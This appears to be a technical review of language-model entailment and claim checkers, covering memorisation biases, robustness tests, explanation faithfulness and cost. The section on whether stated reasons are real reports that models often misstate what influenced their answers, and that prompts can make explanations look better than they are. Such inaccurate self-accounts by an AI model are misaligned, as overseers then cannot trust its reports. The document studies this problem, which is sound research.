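Results with GPT-4 were more mixed. *Are Machines Better at Complex Reasoning?* (Sanyal, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 100 items from each of ten datasets, most with premises of several sentences. A RoBERTa trained on NLI data matched GPT-4 on FEVER and beat it on WANLI, but did worse than GPT-4 on statements made from reading-comprehension questions and on explanations of an answer. RoBERTa had probably trained on some of the NLI datasets in the test, so its good results on those were to be expected. GPT-4 was asked, without demonstrations, whether the hypothesis was correct given the premise.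 It had the best average of all the models tested, with a macro-F1 of 0.79.

Sanyal and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with people and found that they did about equally well on average. People were slightly better when the answer took one simple step, such as understanding a negation, while GPT-4 was much better when it required combining several pieces of a long premise. When the premise lacked a specific detail about the people or events in it, both tended to invent one. A human reviewer can therefore miss unsupported details too.

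### Whether fine-tuning or prompting generalises better

Stacey and colleagues describe two studies with opposite results on whether fine-tuning or prompting generalises better to new data. Mosbach and colleagues (2023) gave models the same 16 examples either as training pairs or as demonstrations, and found that fine-tuning worked better on out-of-distribution data for larger models. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning generalised less well than prompting on reversals and other inferences that follow a rule. In a reversal, a model learns that A is B and must then recognise that B is A.

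These findings don't really contradict each other, because the studies tested different kinds of generalisation. Neither study tested the usual choice in a new domain, between a few demonstrations and thousands of training pairs from elsewhere. Sixteen pairs may also be too few for a model to learn patterns specific to one dataset, whereas ten thousand SNLI pairs appear to be enough, since GPT-4o-mini lost accuracy on other datasets.

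Those losses came from fine-tuning on captions with simple hypotheses, but fine-tuning on other data has raised scores. Seo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 57,000 pairs from ANLI, with answers and reasoning written by a much larger model. It scored between 81 and 82 on their cleaned examples, compared with 73.9 when the same model was given nine demonstrations instead of fine-tuning. Adding 25,000 machine-written statements that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles raised the score to 83.8, with most of the gain on CoverBench and Hover, the benchmarks with complex reasoning.

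Sanyal and colleagues got a similar result with Flan-T5, an open language model with 11 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on three datasets: ANLI, a set of reading-comprehension questions and a set of explanations. Its average macro-F1 rose by 0.07, which brought it about level with GPT-4, and it improved on nine of the ten test datasets, though it had trained on only three of them. They got the best results on question-answering data by training the model to score the right answer above a wrong one by a set margin, instead of labelling each answer as supported or unsupported. The wrong answers in such datasets are often just less plausible than the right one, a difference that yes-or-no labels don't record.

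Both of these fine-tuned models were much smaller than the commercial models that likely compete with GPT-4o-mini, and both started from low scores, so they had more room to improve. Their training data was also harder and more varied than SNLI. A team that wants to run a small model on its own computers has good reason to fine-tune it on similarly hard and varied data. A team that can use a large commercial model has less to gain from fine-tuning, and it risks a greater loss of accuracy if it trains on a narrow dataset.

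## Checking whether the verdict rests on the source text

A checker can score well on a test set without using the source. Suppose a model accepts the claim "Metformin gave the patient nausea" for the metformin record. The verdict is correct, because the record lists nausea as the reason for stopping. But the model may have accepted the claim only because metformin often causes nausea, in which case it would also accept it for a patient who stopped because of a rash. It may even quote the right line of the record as its reason, although that line had no effect on the verdict.

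Such a model's verdict is unfaithful to the source, because it would stay the same if the premise stopped supporting the hypothesis. Its explanation is unfaithful in a different sense, because it does not describe what produced the verdict. Measuring accuracy does not reveal either fault as long as general knowledge and the source agree.

### Answering from memory

The best-known evidence that language models answer entailment questions from memory comes from McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*. They tested LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B, with four demonstrations in the prompt, on short pairs that share two names and differ in the verb phrase. For example, "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", but not the reverse. The main experiment had four steps:

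1. Ask the model, without any premise, whether the hypothesis is true, false or unknown. If the model affirms it, count the hypothesis as *attested*, meaning that the model has probably met it in training.
2. Replace the verb phrase in the premise with a random one. "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" became "George Bush resided in Texas", while the hypothesis was still "George Bush is a politician from Texas".
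3. Ask whether the new premise entails the hypothesis. A random premise rarely does, so nearly every "entailment" is an error.
4. Compare the error rates for attested and unattested hypotheses.

Given random premises, GPT-3.5 answered "entailment" for 41.3% of the attested hypotheses and 18.8% of the others, which makes the error 2.2 times as likely. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA and 2.0 for PaLM. This tendency to call a hypothesis entailed because the model rates it true, regardless of the premise, is *attestation bias*. The researchers read the random premises and found that 9.6% did entail the hypothesis and another 3.8% were undecidable. Some of the counted errors were therefore correct answers, but probably too few to explain why the rate doubled.

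Names seem to trigger the memories. The researchers replaced the names in both texts, which leaves the correct label unchanged, and measured what share of the entailed pairs each model still accepted:

| Names in the pair | LLaMA-65B | GPT-3.5 | PaLM-540B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.4 | 92.3 | 76.2 |
| Placeholders such as "location X" | 66.9 | 75.7 | 50.8 |
| Random rare names | 63.8 | 66.5 | 58.7 |
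| Random common names | 53.7 | 55.3 | 52.4 |

Some of the new sentences are odd, such as one about Helsinki exporting tons of Granny Smith apples. Oddness alone might make a model more cautious. But rare names produce equally odd sentences, and all three models did better with rare names than with common ones.

The bias is most harmful when a hypothesis is true but does not follow from the premise. "Google owns YouTube" does not entail "Google bought YouTube", since a company can own something without having bought it, but a model has learned in training that both are true. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect checker scores 100, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on pairs where its memorized knowledge favored the correct label and 10.8 where it favored the wrong one. PaLM fell from 79.1 to 31.5. GPT-4 also dropped substantially in a smaller test.

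Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true hardly helped. Its error rate fell to 39.0% on attested hypotheses and 17.6% on the others, so it was still 2.2 times as likely to err on the attested ones. Current models follow instructions better, but a line such as "Use only the premise" needs testing before anyone relies on it.

McKenna and colleagues found a second shortcut after replacing names with placeholders, so that the models could not rely on what they had memorized about particular names. With random premises, the models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to answer "entailment" when the hypothesis had a more common verb phrase than the premise. This *frequency bias* often gives the right answer, because specific words entail general ones, as "sprints" entails "runs", and general words tend to be more common. It fails when the more common word is not a generalization of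 the rarer one.

### Newer models and attempted remedies

Later open models also show frequency bias. In *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025) divided the same kind of pairs by whether word frequency suggests the correct label or the wrong one. They tested four models before and after fine-tuning on entailment data. The scores are areas under a curve, and higher is better.

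| Model | Cue right, before | Cue wrong, before | Cue right, after | Cue wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 61.7 | 85.2 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B | 73.5 | 65.0 | 80.8 | 62.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.3 | 57.2 | 83.6 | 58.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.3 | 70.6 | 85.3 | 69.7 |

Fine-tuning raised the scores by up to 18 points where the word-frequency cue was right and changed them by less than three points where it was wrong. The models apparently improved mostly by using this cue better. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*, had built the training data to stop models from relying on remembered facts. It consists of counterfactual pairs, which are valid inferences between untrue statements. A model can't use remembered facts on these pairs, but it can still use word frequency.

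Stronger models appear to be better at judging whether a conclusion follows, regardless of whether it is plausible. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms, such as "All things with an engine need oil; cars need oil; therefore, cars have engines", where the conclusion is true but does not follow. It measured *belief bias* as accuracy on syllogisms where logic and plausibility agree, minus accuracy where they conflict. The difference averaged 10.8 points, ranging from below 2 for the best models to 46.9 for a weak one.

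The largest differences may have little to do with belief. Half of the syllogisms use invented words such as "blargs", and the researchers counted their conclusions as unbelievable. Their totals imply that 64 of the 82 syllogisms in the "agree" group are invalid, but only 20 of the 78 in the "conflict" group. A program that called every syllogism invalid would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, and so show a belief bias of 52 points without considering plausibility. The near-zero differences for the best models are more convincing, because giving the same answer every time could not produce them.

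Poddar and colleagues also tried a prompt with four demonstrations, including one with a plausible conclusion that does not follow. Average accuracy was 3.6 points lower than without demonstrations, so including one such example does not reliably solve the problem.

Having the model reason before it answers may help more. *DERELAB* (2026) tests for a related fault, in which models hold on to an earlier conclusion when new evidence goes against it. This bias was statistically significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. It was close to zero for Qwen3-32B with extended thinking on one of the two reasoning types, but this is one model on a different task.

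Another approach uses facts that the model memorized in training. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models*, have a model rewrite the premise as several alternatives that match such facts, ask the entailment question about each, and pool the answers. For instance, to find out whether buying a company entails owning it, one could ask about several well-known purchases. This suits general relations between verbs but is less useful for a patient's record, where the question is usually what happened to one person.

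### Task calibration

A user with access to the model's probabilities can try to subtract what the model would have answered without the full pair. Li, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Task Calibration*, run each pair three times: complete, with only the premise, and with only the hypothesis. Each label then gets the score

p(both) × log [ p(both)² / (p(premise only) × p(hypothesis only)) ]

and the label with the highest score is the verdict. Here are invented probabilities for the metformin record and the claim that the patient has type 2 diabetes:

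| Input | Entailment | Not entailment |
|---|---|---|
| Record and claim | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Record only | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Claim only | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Calibrated score | −0.15 | 0.32 |

The uncorrected verdict is entailment. But the model gave the claim a probability of 0.80 without the record and 0.55 with it. The correction treats this drop as evidence against entailment and reverses the verdict. Ordinary answer-bias correction subtracts the same average from every pair, so it can't adjust for a claim that is especially believable.

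Li and colleagues tested task calibration on three small models, without demonstrations, using 13 datasets, including some for stance detection and paraphrase. It improved on the uncorrected model every time. Mistral 7B rose from 66.4% to 68.1% on MultiNLI and from 60.7% to 82.1% on CB. Llama 2 7B rose from 39.9% to 63.4% on SciTail, but always answering "neutral" would score about the same.

They also report that over 90% of Mistral's errors on SciTail matched the answer it gave when shown only the hypothesis. This does not prove that the hypothesis caused the errors, because with two labels, the errors will also match if a model answers "entailment" too often both with and without the premise. The method also triples the number of runs and doesn't work with services that hide probabilities, so it is worth trying only if simpler tests show that the model often answers from the hypothesis.

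### What survives when the nouns are gone

Seven years after their tests of SNLI-trained classifiers, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed whole classes of words from both texts and measured how much accuracy remained. Without its nouns, the metformin record reads "The started in and stopped after two because of", and the first hypothesis reads "The is taking". Nobody could sensibly label that pair, so a model that still gets many such pairs right must be using something other than the meaning of the full sentences.

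They tested eight language models, and fine-tuned encoders for comparison. To compare systems with different accuracies, they calculated the share of above-chance performance that each one kept:

R = 100 × (score with words removed − chance) / (score on the full text − chance)

The encoder RoBERTa scores 87.8% on MultiNLI with all the words and 72.8% with the nouns removed. R is the percentage of above-chance accuracy that remains after the removal. Chance is 33.3% for three labels, so R = 100 × (72.8 − 33.3) / (87.8 − 33.3) = 72. R is 100 if accuracy doesn't drop and 0 if it falls to chance. The table gives R for inputs without nouns, with ANLI averaged over its three parts.

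| System | MultiNLI | ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 72 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 43 | 38 |

Every system that answers directly keeps 36% to 72% on MultiNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI's deliberately misleading pairs. Judging by the two OLMo models, size makes little difference. Grok, which reasons before answering, keeps about the same share on both datasets, but this result comes from only one model and 400 items per dataset.

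Removing words also makes models favour one label, which can be mistaken for a loss of ability. When the nouns were removed, DeepSeek gave the same label to 87% of the MultiNLI items. Its raw accuracy implies an R of 22, but correcting for this bias raises that to 49. Mistral and Grok returned no label probabilities, so their figures are uncorrected and may be too low.

### Remembered test items or telltale wording

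MultiNLI has been public since 2017, so a language model might recognise its items even with words missing. Alternatively, the telltale wording that lets a classifier guess the label from the hypothesis might survive when the nouns go. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for contamination in three ways:

- They hid a word in each item and asked Qwen to restore it. Counting only words that appeared nowhere else in the item, Qwen restored 29% on MultiNLI and 27% to 34% on the parts of ANLI.
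- They measured how probable a model found the least predictable words in each item, since text seen in training tends to score higher. For the larger OLMo, the first two parts of ANLI scored highest. Their premises come from Wikipedia, so the model may simply know the articles.
- They searched the public training data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3, for 13-word sequences from the items. They found 72% and 71% of the premises in the first two parts of ANLI, but only 21% of those in MultiNLI. Long hypotheses from either dataset rarely appeared.

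Memorisation should make the models more robust on ANLI, whose premises are more common in the training data, but they are less robust on it. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also compared items whose premises they had found with items whose premises they had not. Of 80 comparisons, 7 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 4. The differences went in both directions. However, the search misses reworded copies, and only the companies can search the closed models' training data.

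The evidence that models rely on telltale wording is stronger for some models than for others. When the nouns were removed, the larger OLMo lost 7.5 points less on MultiNLI items that a hypothesis-only classifier gets right than on other items. When the whole premise was removed, it lost 18.1 points less. GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on the items the classifier gets right when the nouns were removed, and Mistral and Grok showed no reliable difference. These closed models may still have memorised MultiNLI.

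The researchers made new items that no tested model could have seen, using premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote hypotheses for most of the premises in two styles, one following MultiNLI's instructions and the other avoiding known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Fourteen volunteers labelled the items, and the researchers kept only those where every label matched the intended one. The remaining 368 items included 168 in MultiNLI's style, 148 in the style that avoids known cues, and 52 pairs of sentences from successive versions of Wikipedia articles.

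The table gives accuracy on the full text of the items without cues, then R for both styles after two kinds of removal.

| Model | Accuracy, no cues | No nouns: MultiNLI style | No nouns: no cues | Only nouns and verbs: MultiNLI style | Only nouns and verbs: no cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97.3 | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 98.0 | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 94.6 | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
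| Muse Glimmer 30B | 98.0 | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 94.6 | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.6 | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 93.2 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 93.9 | 50 | 42 | – | – |

When nouns are removed, all eight models keep more of their performance on the items in MultiNLI's style. When only nouns and verbs remain, the order reverses. Telltale wording explains both results, because many of the cues are function words such as "no", "not" and "never". Removing nouns leaves these words in place, while keeping only nouns and verbs deletes them. Memorisation can't explain either result, since the items were new.

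The hypotheses without cues are also longer, so they may have more nouns and verbs left for the models to use, which could account for part of the reversal. Because all the models judged the same few hundred items, their agreement is weaker evidence than eight separate experiments would be.

The best evidence in the models' favour is in the accuracy column. With the full text and no known cues, they label 93% to 98% of items correctly, so they can draw the inference from the premise. These items are easy, since the researchers discarded any on which a volunteer disagreed with the intended label. Still, a model that uses cues in MultiNLI does not necessarily need them. Its use of cues is a reason to distrust a MultiNLI score as proof that it relies on the premise, but does not show that it ignores the premise in a new domain.

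### When the model already knows the answer

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis then tested five language models on BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark of 1,519 yes/no questions, each with passages of evidence. A simple classifier that saw only the questions did no better than always giving the most common answer, so the answers are hard to predict from the wording alone. Without any of the evidence, the language models still kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance, measured by the area under the ROC curve. On MultiNLI, the same models kept 26% to 51% when they saw only the hypothesis. GPT-4o kept 89% on BioASQ and 27% on MultiNLI.

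The models most likely answer from biomedical knowledge, which can't replace the source text when checking whether the text supports a claim.

The errors also leaned toward "yes", which most of the models answered more often as the researchers removed more of the evidence. On questions where "yes" was correct, every model except Qwen stayed 97% to 100% accurate, whatever evidence was missing. A user who tested such a model only on supported claims would therefore miss the problem.

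This matters most in specialist domains because their documents mostly agree with what experts believe. Most patients on metformin have type 2 diabetes, and most non-disclosure agreements let the receiving party share information with its employees. A checker that relies on what is usual will therefore do well on a random sample of claims. It will fail on the patient with an unusual diagnosis or the contract with an unusual clause, and those are the cases that make checking worthwhile. Keeping the documents private does not prevent this, because a model can predict what such records usually contain without having memorised them.

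### Five changes to the metformin record

A user can test for these faults by changing one thing at a time and running the checker again. This works best with claims that general knowledge makes plausible, such as the claim about nausea. The drug "zolvarin" is invented.

| Change | Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The patient started metformin in March and stopped after two weeks because of nausea. | Metformin gave the patient nausea. | entailment |
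| Remove the premise | (blank) | Metformin gave the patient nausea. | neutral |
| Swap in an unrelated premise | The patient had a cataract removed in March. | Metformin gave the patient nausea. | neutral |
| Reverse a fact | The patient started metformin in March and stopped after two weeks because of a rash. There was no nausea. | Metformin gave the patient nausea. | contradiction |
| Replace a name | The patient started zolvarin in March and stopped after two weeks because of nausea. | Zolvarin gave the patient nausea. | entailment |
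| Reword the hypothesis | The patient started metformin in March and stopped after two weeks because of nausea. | The patient felt sick while taking metformin. | entailment |

One check is to remove the premise and run the model on the claim alone. If the model still answers "entailment", it can reach that verdict without the premise, through general knowledge, telltale wording in the claim or a preference for one label. It may still use the premise when it has one, but a correct verdict on this claim is only weak evidence that it did. Some models will reply that the premise is missing, and the user should count those replies separately.

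**Swapping in an unrelated premise.** A model may detect a blank premise but accept a claim when the premise contains any text at all. A harder version of this test, based on McKenna and colleagues' random premises, keeps the names but changes what happened, as in "The patient asked about metformin in March." If the model accepts the claim with this premise but not with the unrelated one about a cataract, the shared drug name is probably enough to cause the error.

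**Reversing a fact** in the premise is the most informative test. If the verdict changes to contradiction, it depends on the premise, even if the model would have accepted the claim without one. If the verdict stays at entailment, either the model missed the change or its prior expectations outweighed it. A second language model can write the edits. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) gives a prompt for making the smallest change to the premise that produces a chosen label, with the hypothesis fixed. A person should check each edit, because the new label may be wrong.

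A user can replace a name in both the source text and the claim with an invented one. If the correct label does not depend on the name, a changed verdict suggests that the model relies on familiarity with the original. The claim "The patient has tried a diabetes drug" would not suit this test. If the drug's name were replaced with the invented name "zolvarin", the correct label would become neutral, because nobody knows what zolvarin treats.

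If rewording the hypothesis changes the verdict but not the meaning, the model is probably relying on shared words. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri had a language model fully reword sentences containing metaphors as literal ones. Although this should make the inference easier, average accuracy fell from 92.1% to 85.9% for Qwen2.5 72B and from 89.9% to 86.3% for Llama 3.3 70B. They attribute such results to word overlap and sentence length. But they kept the original labels after rewording, so some of the drop may come from paraphrases that changed the meaning.

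About forty claims are enough to find a serious problem. The user should include some that are neutral or contradicted in the original record, and should look at all the tests together, since a checker that always outputs "neutral" passes the tests that use a blank or unrelated premise. It also helps to run the unchanged pairs twice, because if 3 of 40 verdicts change between identical runs, 4 changes after rewording are very little evidence that the rewording had an effect.

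### Whether the stated reason is the real one

A faithful explanation has to match what changes the verdict, which can't be judged just by reading the explanation. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) describes a test by Atanasova and colleagues in which a helper model inserts words into the input. If the insertion changes the verdict but the new explanation does not mention the inserted words, the explanation counts as unfaithful. For example, if adding "possibly" before "because of nausea" changes a verdict from entailment to neutral, and the model explains that the record does not name a drug, the explanation fails the test because it omits "possibly". Passing the test does not prove that an explanation is faithful, because a model may mention the inserted word and still misdescribe its effect.

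Another test asks the model to predict its own behaviour. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, adapted a procedure from *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024):

1. The model labels a text.
2. It edits the text as little as possible so that its own label would change.
3. It labels the edited text.

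The explanation counts as faithful if the label changes. The researchers tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, from 1 billion to over 70 billion weights, on film reviews and on e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which people marked the words that justify each label. Averaged over both tasks, the success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size, though that can't continue once the rate nears 100%.

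When asked to name the key evidence before editing, the models more often edited the words that people had marked, but their edits changed the label less often. A prompt can therefore make explanations look more sensible to a reviewer while making them less accurate about the model. Even success on this test shows only that the model can write a text that it labels differently, which is not quite the same as knowing why it labelled the first one as it did.

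Frontier models are poor at reporting what influenced them, at least when the influence is a user's suggestion. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven of these models general-knowledge questions with a suggested answer, and had each model finish by naming any information it had relied on. They then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. When a model had first given the suggested answer, they counted the suggestion as an influence if the model repeated that answer at most once in the four runs, and as making no difference if it repeated it at least three times.

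Nine of the models acknowledged an influential suggestion in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 55%, but it also credited 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference. For GPT-5 mini, the figures were 71% and 65%. When each model's accuracy on influential suggestions is averaged with its accuracy on uninfluential ones, the eleven models score between 50% and 66%, and guessing would score 50%.

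Training helped only when it targeted the final statement, which is the part the user reads. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on the models' own answers, with each final statement corrected to match the removal test, and scores rose to between 85% and 90%. When they instead trained a model to acknowledge the influence in its reasoning, it scored 74% in its reasoning but still only 50% in its final statement. Untrained models scored well below the trained ones even when the prompt stated the criterion.

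These were trivia questions, not entailment judgements, and a suggested answer differs from a source document. But the experiment gives little reason to trust a checker's statement that it used only the record. The removal test is easy to apply to source checking if the model quotes its evidence, because the user can delete the quoted sentence and run the pair again. Suppose a file contains "Started metformin in March" and "Metformin stopped after two weeks", and the model labels the claim "The patient is taking metformin" a contradiction, quoting the second sentence. Without that sentence, nothing in the file contradicts the claim. If the model still outputs "contradiction", its verdict did not depend on the quoted sentence.

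## Choosing a checker and keeping it under test

The choice of checker depends on several things as well as test scores: how many labelled pairs an organisation has, how many claims it checks, whether the text may leave its computers, how soon it needs a verdict and how serious a missed error would be. A hospital that checks fifty discharge letters a day and a company that checks millions of chatbot answers could therefore get the same test scores and still be right to choose different checkers.

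The table compares four options. A small fact verifier, such as MiniCheck, checks only whether a document supports a statement, and was trained partly on a larger model's output.

| Checker | Labelled pairs needed | Suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made NLI classifier | a test set | short everyday text | often fails on long or specialist documents |
| Classifier fine-tuned on the domain | a test set and hundreds or thousands for training | a fixed task with its own label rules, large volumes, private text | needs retraining when the rules change |
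| Prompted large model | a test set and a few demonstrations | new domains, scattered evidence, costly errors | price, delay, often sending text to another company |
| Small fact verifier | a test set | large volumes, private text, quick answers | only two labels, weaker on scattered evidence |

A ready-made NLI classifier is rarely the best choice for checking claims against documents. On LLM-AggreFact, a human-labeled collection of such claims, two models trained on NLI data scored about 61 in 2024, where guessing scores 50. A small verifier the same size as one of them scored 74.7. The classifier's remaining advantage is its third label, which separates claims the document contradicts from claims it neither supports nor contradicts.

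Someone without training data will therefore usually choose between a prompted large model and a small verifier. A small verifier is easier to use with confidential text because it can run locally. *ThinknCheck* (2026), which presents a verifier that reasons before its verdict, lists privacy and data security among the drawbacks of large closed models. Small verifiers are also fast. Bespoke Labs, in *Bespoke MiniCheck*, reports about 200 milliseconds per check on one graphics processor (GPU), but *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) measured a median of about 19 seconds for DeepSeek-R1, which reasons first, on the shorter task of checking a bibliography entry. A large model is worth the wait when a missed error could harm a patient, or when the evidence is spread over several pages, where MiniCheck did worse than few-shot models.

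A team with training data but little computing power should consider fine-tuning. In *Small LLMs for Medical NLP*, Ferrazzi, Franzin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small language models on about 5,500 Italian medical examples, taking about two hours per model. The best model, with 1.7 billion weights, scored 9.2 points higher on average than a 32-billion-weight model prompted with four demonstrations, though none of the tasks was NLI. The larger model would also have been much harder for a hospital to run.

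### How MiniCheck learned from a larger model

Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, wanted training pairs in which a claim contains several facts and each fact depends on more than one sentence. They built half of them from claims written by people:

1. GPT-3.5 splits a claim into single facts, such as "The patient stopped metformin in March".
2. GPT-4 writes two sentences that support the fact only together, such as "The patient stopped the new tablets in March" and "The new tablets were metformin".
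3. GPT-4 writes a document that contains all these sentences in its own words. The document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes the document again without one of the sentences. If a further check by GPT-4 finds that the missing fact no longer follows, the new document does not support the claim.
5. The program joins different subsets of the facts into shorter claims and pairs them with the same documents.

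After the last step, some documents support a given claim and others don't, so the label is hard to predict from the claim's wording alone. The metformin example is invented.

The other half starts from real documents, because invented ones may not resemble those the verifier will be used on. GPT-4 summarises each third of a document in one sentence. The program then deletes sentences from that third, one at a time, and GPT-4 judges whether each fact in the summary still follows. GPT-4 also judges the summary against the other two thirds, which may support it indirectly.

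MiniCheck is Flan-T5, a language model with 770 million weights, fine-tuned on 14,000 synthetic pairs and 21,000 ANLI pairs that had fooled earlier models. It scored 74.7 on *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. GPT-4 scored 75.3. Flan-T5 fine-tuned on the ANLI pairs alone scored 59.9, so the synthetic pairs helped even though people who checked 80 of them agreed with only about 79% of the labels.

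Splitting each claim into facts before checking required two to four times as many checks. It lowered MiniCheck's score by 1.4 points and raised GPT-4's by 0.3, so it is not a reliable way to gain accuracy.

### Small verifiers in 2026

A later version of MiniCheck, with 7 billion weights, was trained on pairs written by Llama 3.1 405B. It led the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard for a time with a score of 77.4. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that the best published single model as of November 2026 was nimble-v4-max, which has 27 billion weights and scored 79.5. A smaller version, with 9 billion weights, scored 77.8, barely more than MiniCheck.

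Problems with the labels may partly explain this slow progress. The leading systems all score about 60 on ExpertQA, one of the 11 datasets, and Seo and colleagues found many wrong or ambiguous labels in a sample drawn mostly from the same collection. A one-point difference on this leaderboard is not a good reason to choose one model over another.

How the models err differs more than their scores. Hobbs and Hinson sell GauntletScore, which combines the answers of three models, and they also tested each model alone on 2,992 claims:

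| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7 |
| Decision model B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8 |
| General frontier model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6 |
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0 |

The frontier model misses a fifth of the unsupported claims, while the decision models miss a third. But the decision models wrongly reject half as many supported claims, so the frontier model's balanced accuracy is only a point or two higher. Each model had only one prompt, and a different prompt or threshold might change these rates.

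### Replacing the classifiers of 24 papers

The two decision models in the table are *typed decision models*, a kind of model that several companies released in 2026. Such a model takes a text and a question with a fixed set of answers, and returns a probability for each answer without generating text. The user doesn't need to train it.

In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) replaced the original predictor in each of 24 published papers with one of these models, TypeSafe's Jev. They kept each paper's test items and measure, and worded the questions using that paper's label definitions. Jev matched or beat the original on 12 of 46 test sets, counting a score up to half a point lower as a match. They chose the papers by hand and included many that they expected to be hard, so Jev's success rate on other tasks could be quite different.

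Whether the original method had trained on the paper's labels mattered most. Jev succeeded on all 8 test sets where it had not, but on only 4 of the 38 where it had. Jev also lost on all five sets with more than 300 possible labels. These three sets are closest to entailment checking:

| Test set | Jev | Original method | Prompted language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FENICE: is a summary faithful to a story? | 77.4 | 65.7 | – |
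| MISMATCHED: how are two scientific sentences related? | 71.2 | 78.2 | 55.6 |
| INLI: is an entailment explicit or implied, or is there none? | 76.8 | 92.4 | 77.0 |

The comparison on FENICE is only approximate because Šuppa and Kopčan had to use different summaries from those used in the original paper. On INLI, a model loses points for confusing explicit with implied entailment, which would not matter to someone who only wants to know whether the source supports the claim.

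For 18 of the 34 sets where Jev fell short, the researchers mainly blamed labelling conventions that the label's name doesn't reveal. A checker can learn such conventions from training examples. With 500 labelled INLI examples, a search for better questions raised Jev to about 82%, while an encoder and an open language model, each fine-tuned on the same examples, both reached about 86%. All three methods also used several hundred validation labels, so a team would need more than 500 labels in total.

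### What 100,000 claims cost

*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) calculates the cost of checking 495 LLM-AggreFact claims with Jev and with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at October 2026 list prices. The table scales these figures to 100,000 claims and adds estimates for two versions of MiniCheck. The estimate for the smaller version uses its developers' 2024 rate of $0.80 per GPU-hour. The estimate for the larger version uses Bespoke Labs' figure of 200 milliseconds per check and an assumed rate of $3 per GPU-hour.

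| Checker | 1,000 claims | 100,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck, 770 million weights | $0.02 | $2 |
| Jev | $0.05 | $5 |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion weights | $0.17 | $17 |
| Jev, with about a third of claims passed to GPT-6 Astra | $2.92 | $292 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning effort | $8.93 | $893 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning effort | $10.70 | $1,070 |

The GPT-6 Astra requests averaged only 843 tokens, and longer documents cost far more. The published costs and token counts imply a price of about $10 per million input tokens. At that price, for every 100,000 claims, adding 500 tokens of label definitions and demonstrations to each request would cost another $500, and adding a 10,000-token patient file to each would cost about $10,000, before any discount for repeated text.

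One request can check several claims against the same document. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 judge every sentence of a summary at once, which cut the cost on two datasets from $16.70 to $6.72 with almost the same accuracy.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 5% of the 100,000 claims are unsupported, and a checker catches 90% of these but also flags 10% of the supported ones.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
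|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Supported | 9,500 | 85,500 | 95,000 |
| Total | 14,000 | 86,000 | 100,000 |

The checker is right about 90% of all claims, but only 4,500 of its 14,000 flags are correct, or 32%. In general,

share of flags that are correct = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of claims that are unsupported, r is the share of those that the checker catches, and f is the share of supported claims that it wrongly flags. With the same r and f, 90% of flags would be correct if half the claims were unsupported, but only 8% if one in a hundred were. Many test sets have equal numbers of each label, so the precision measured on them says little about precision in use.

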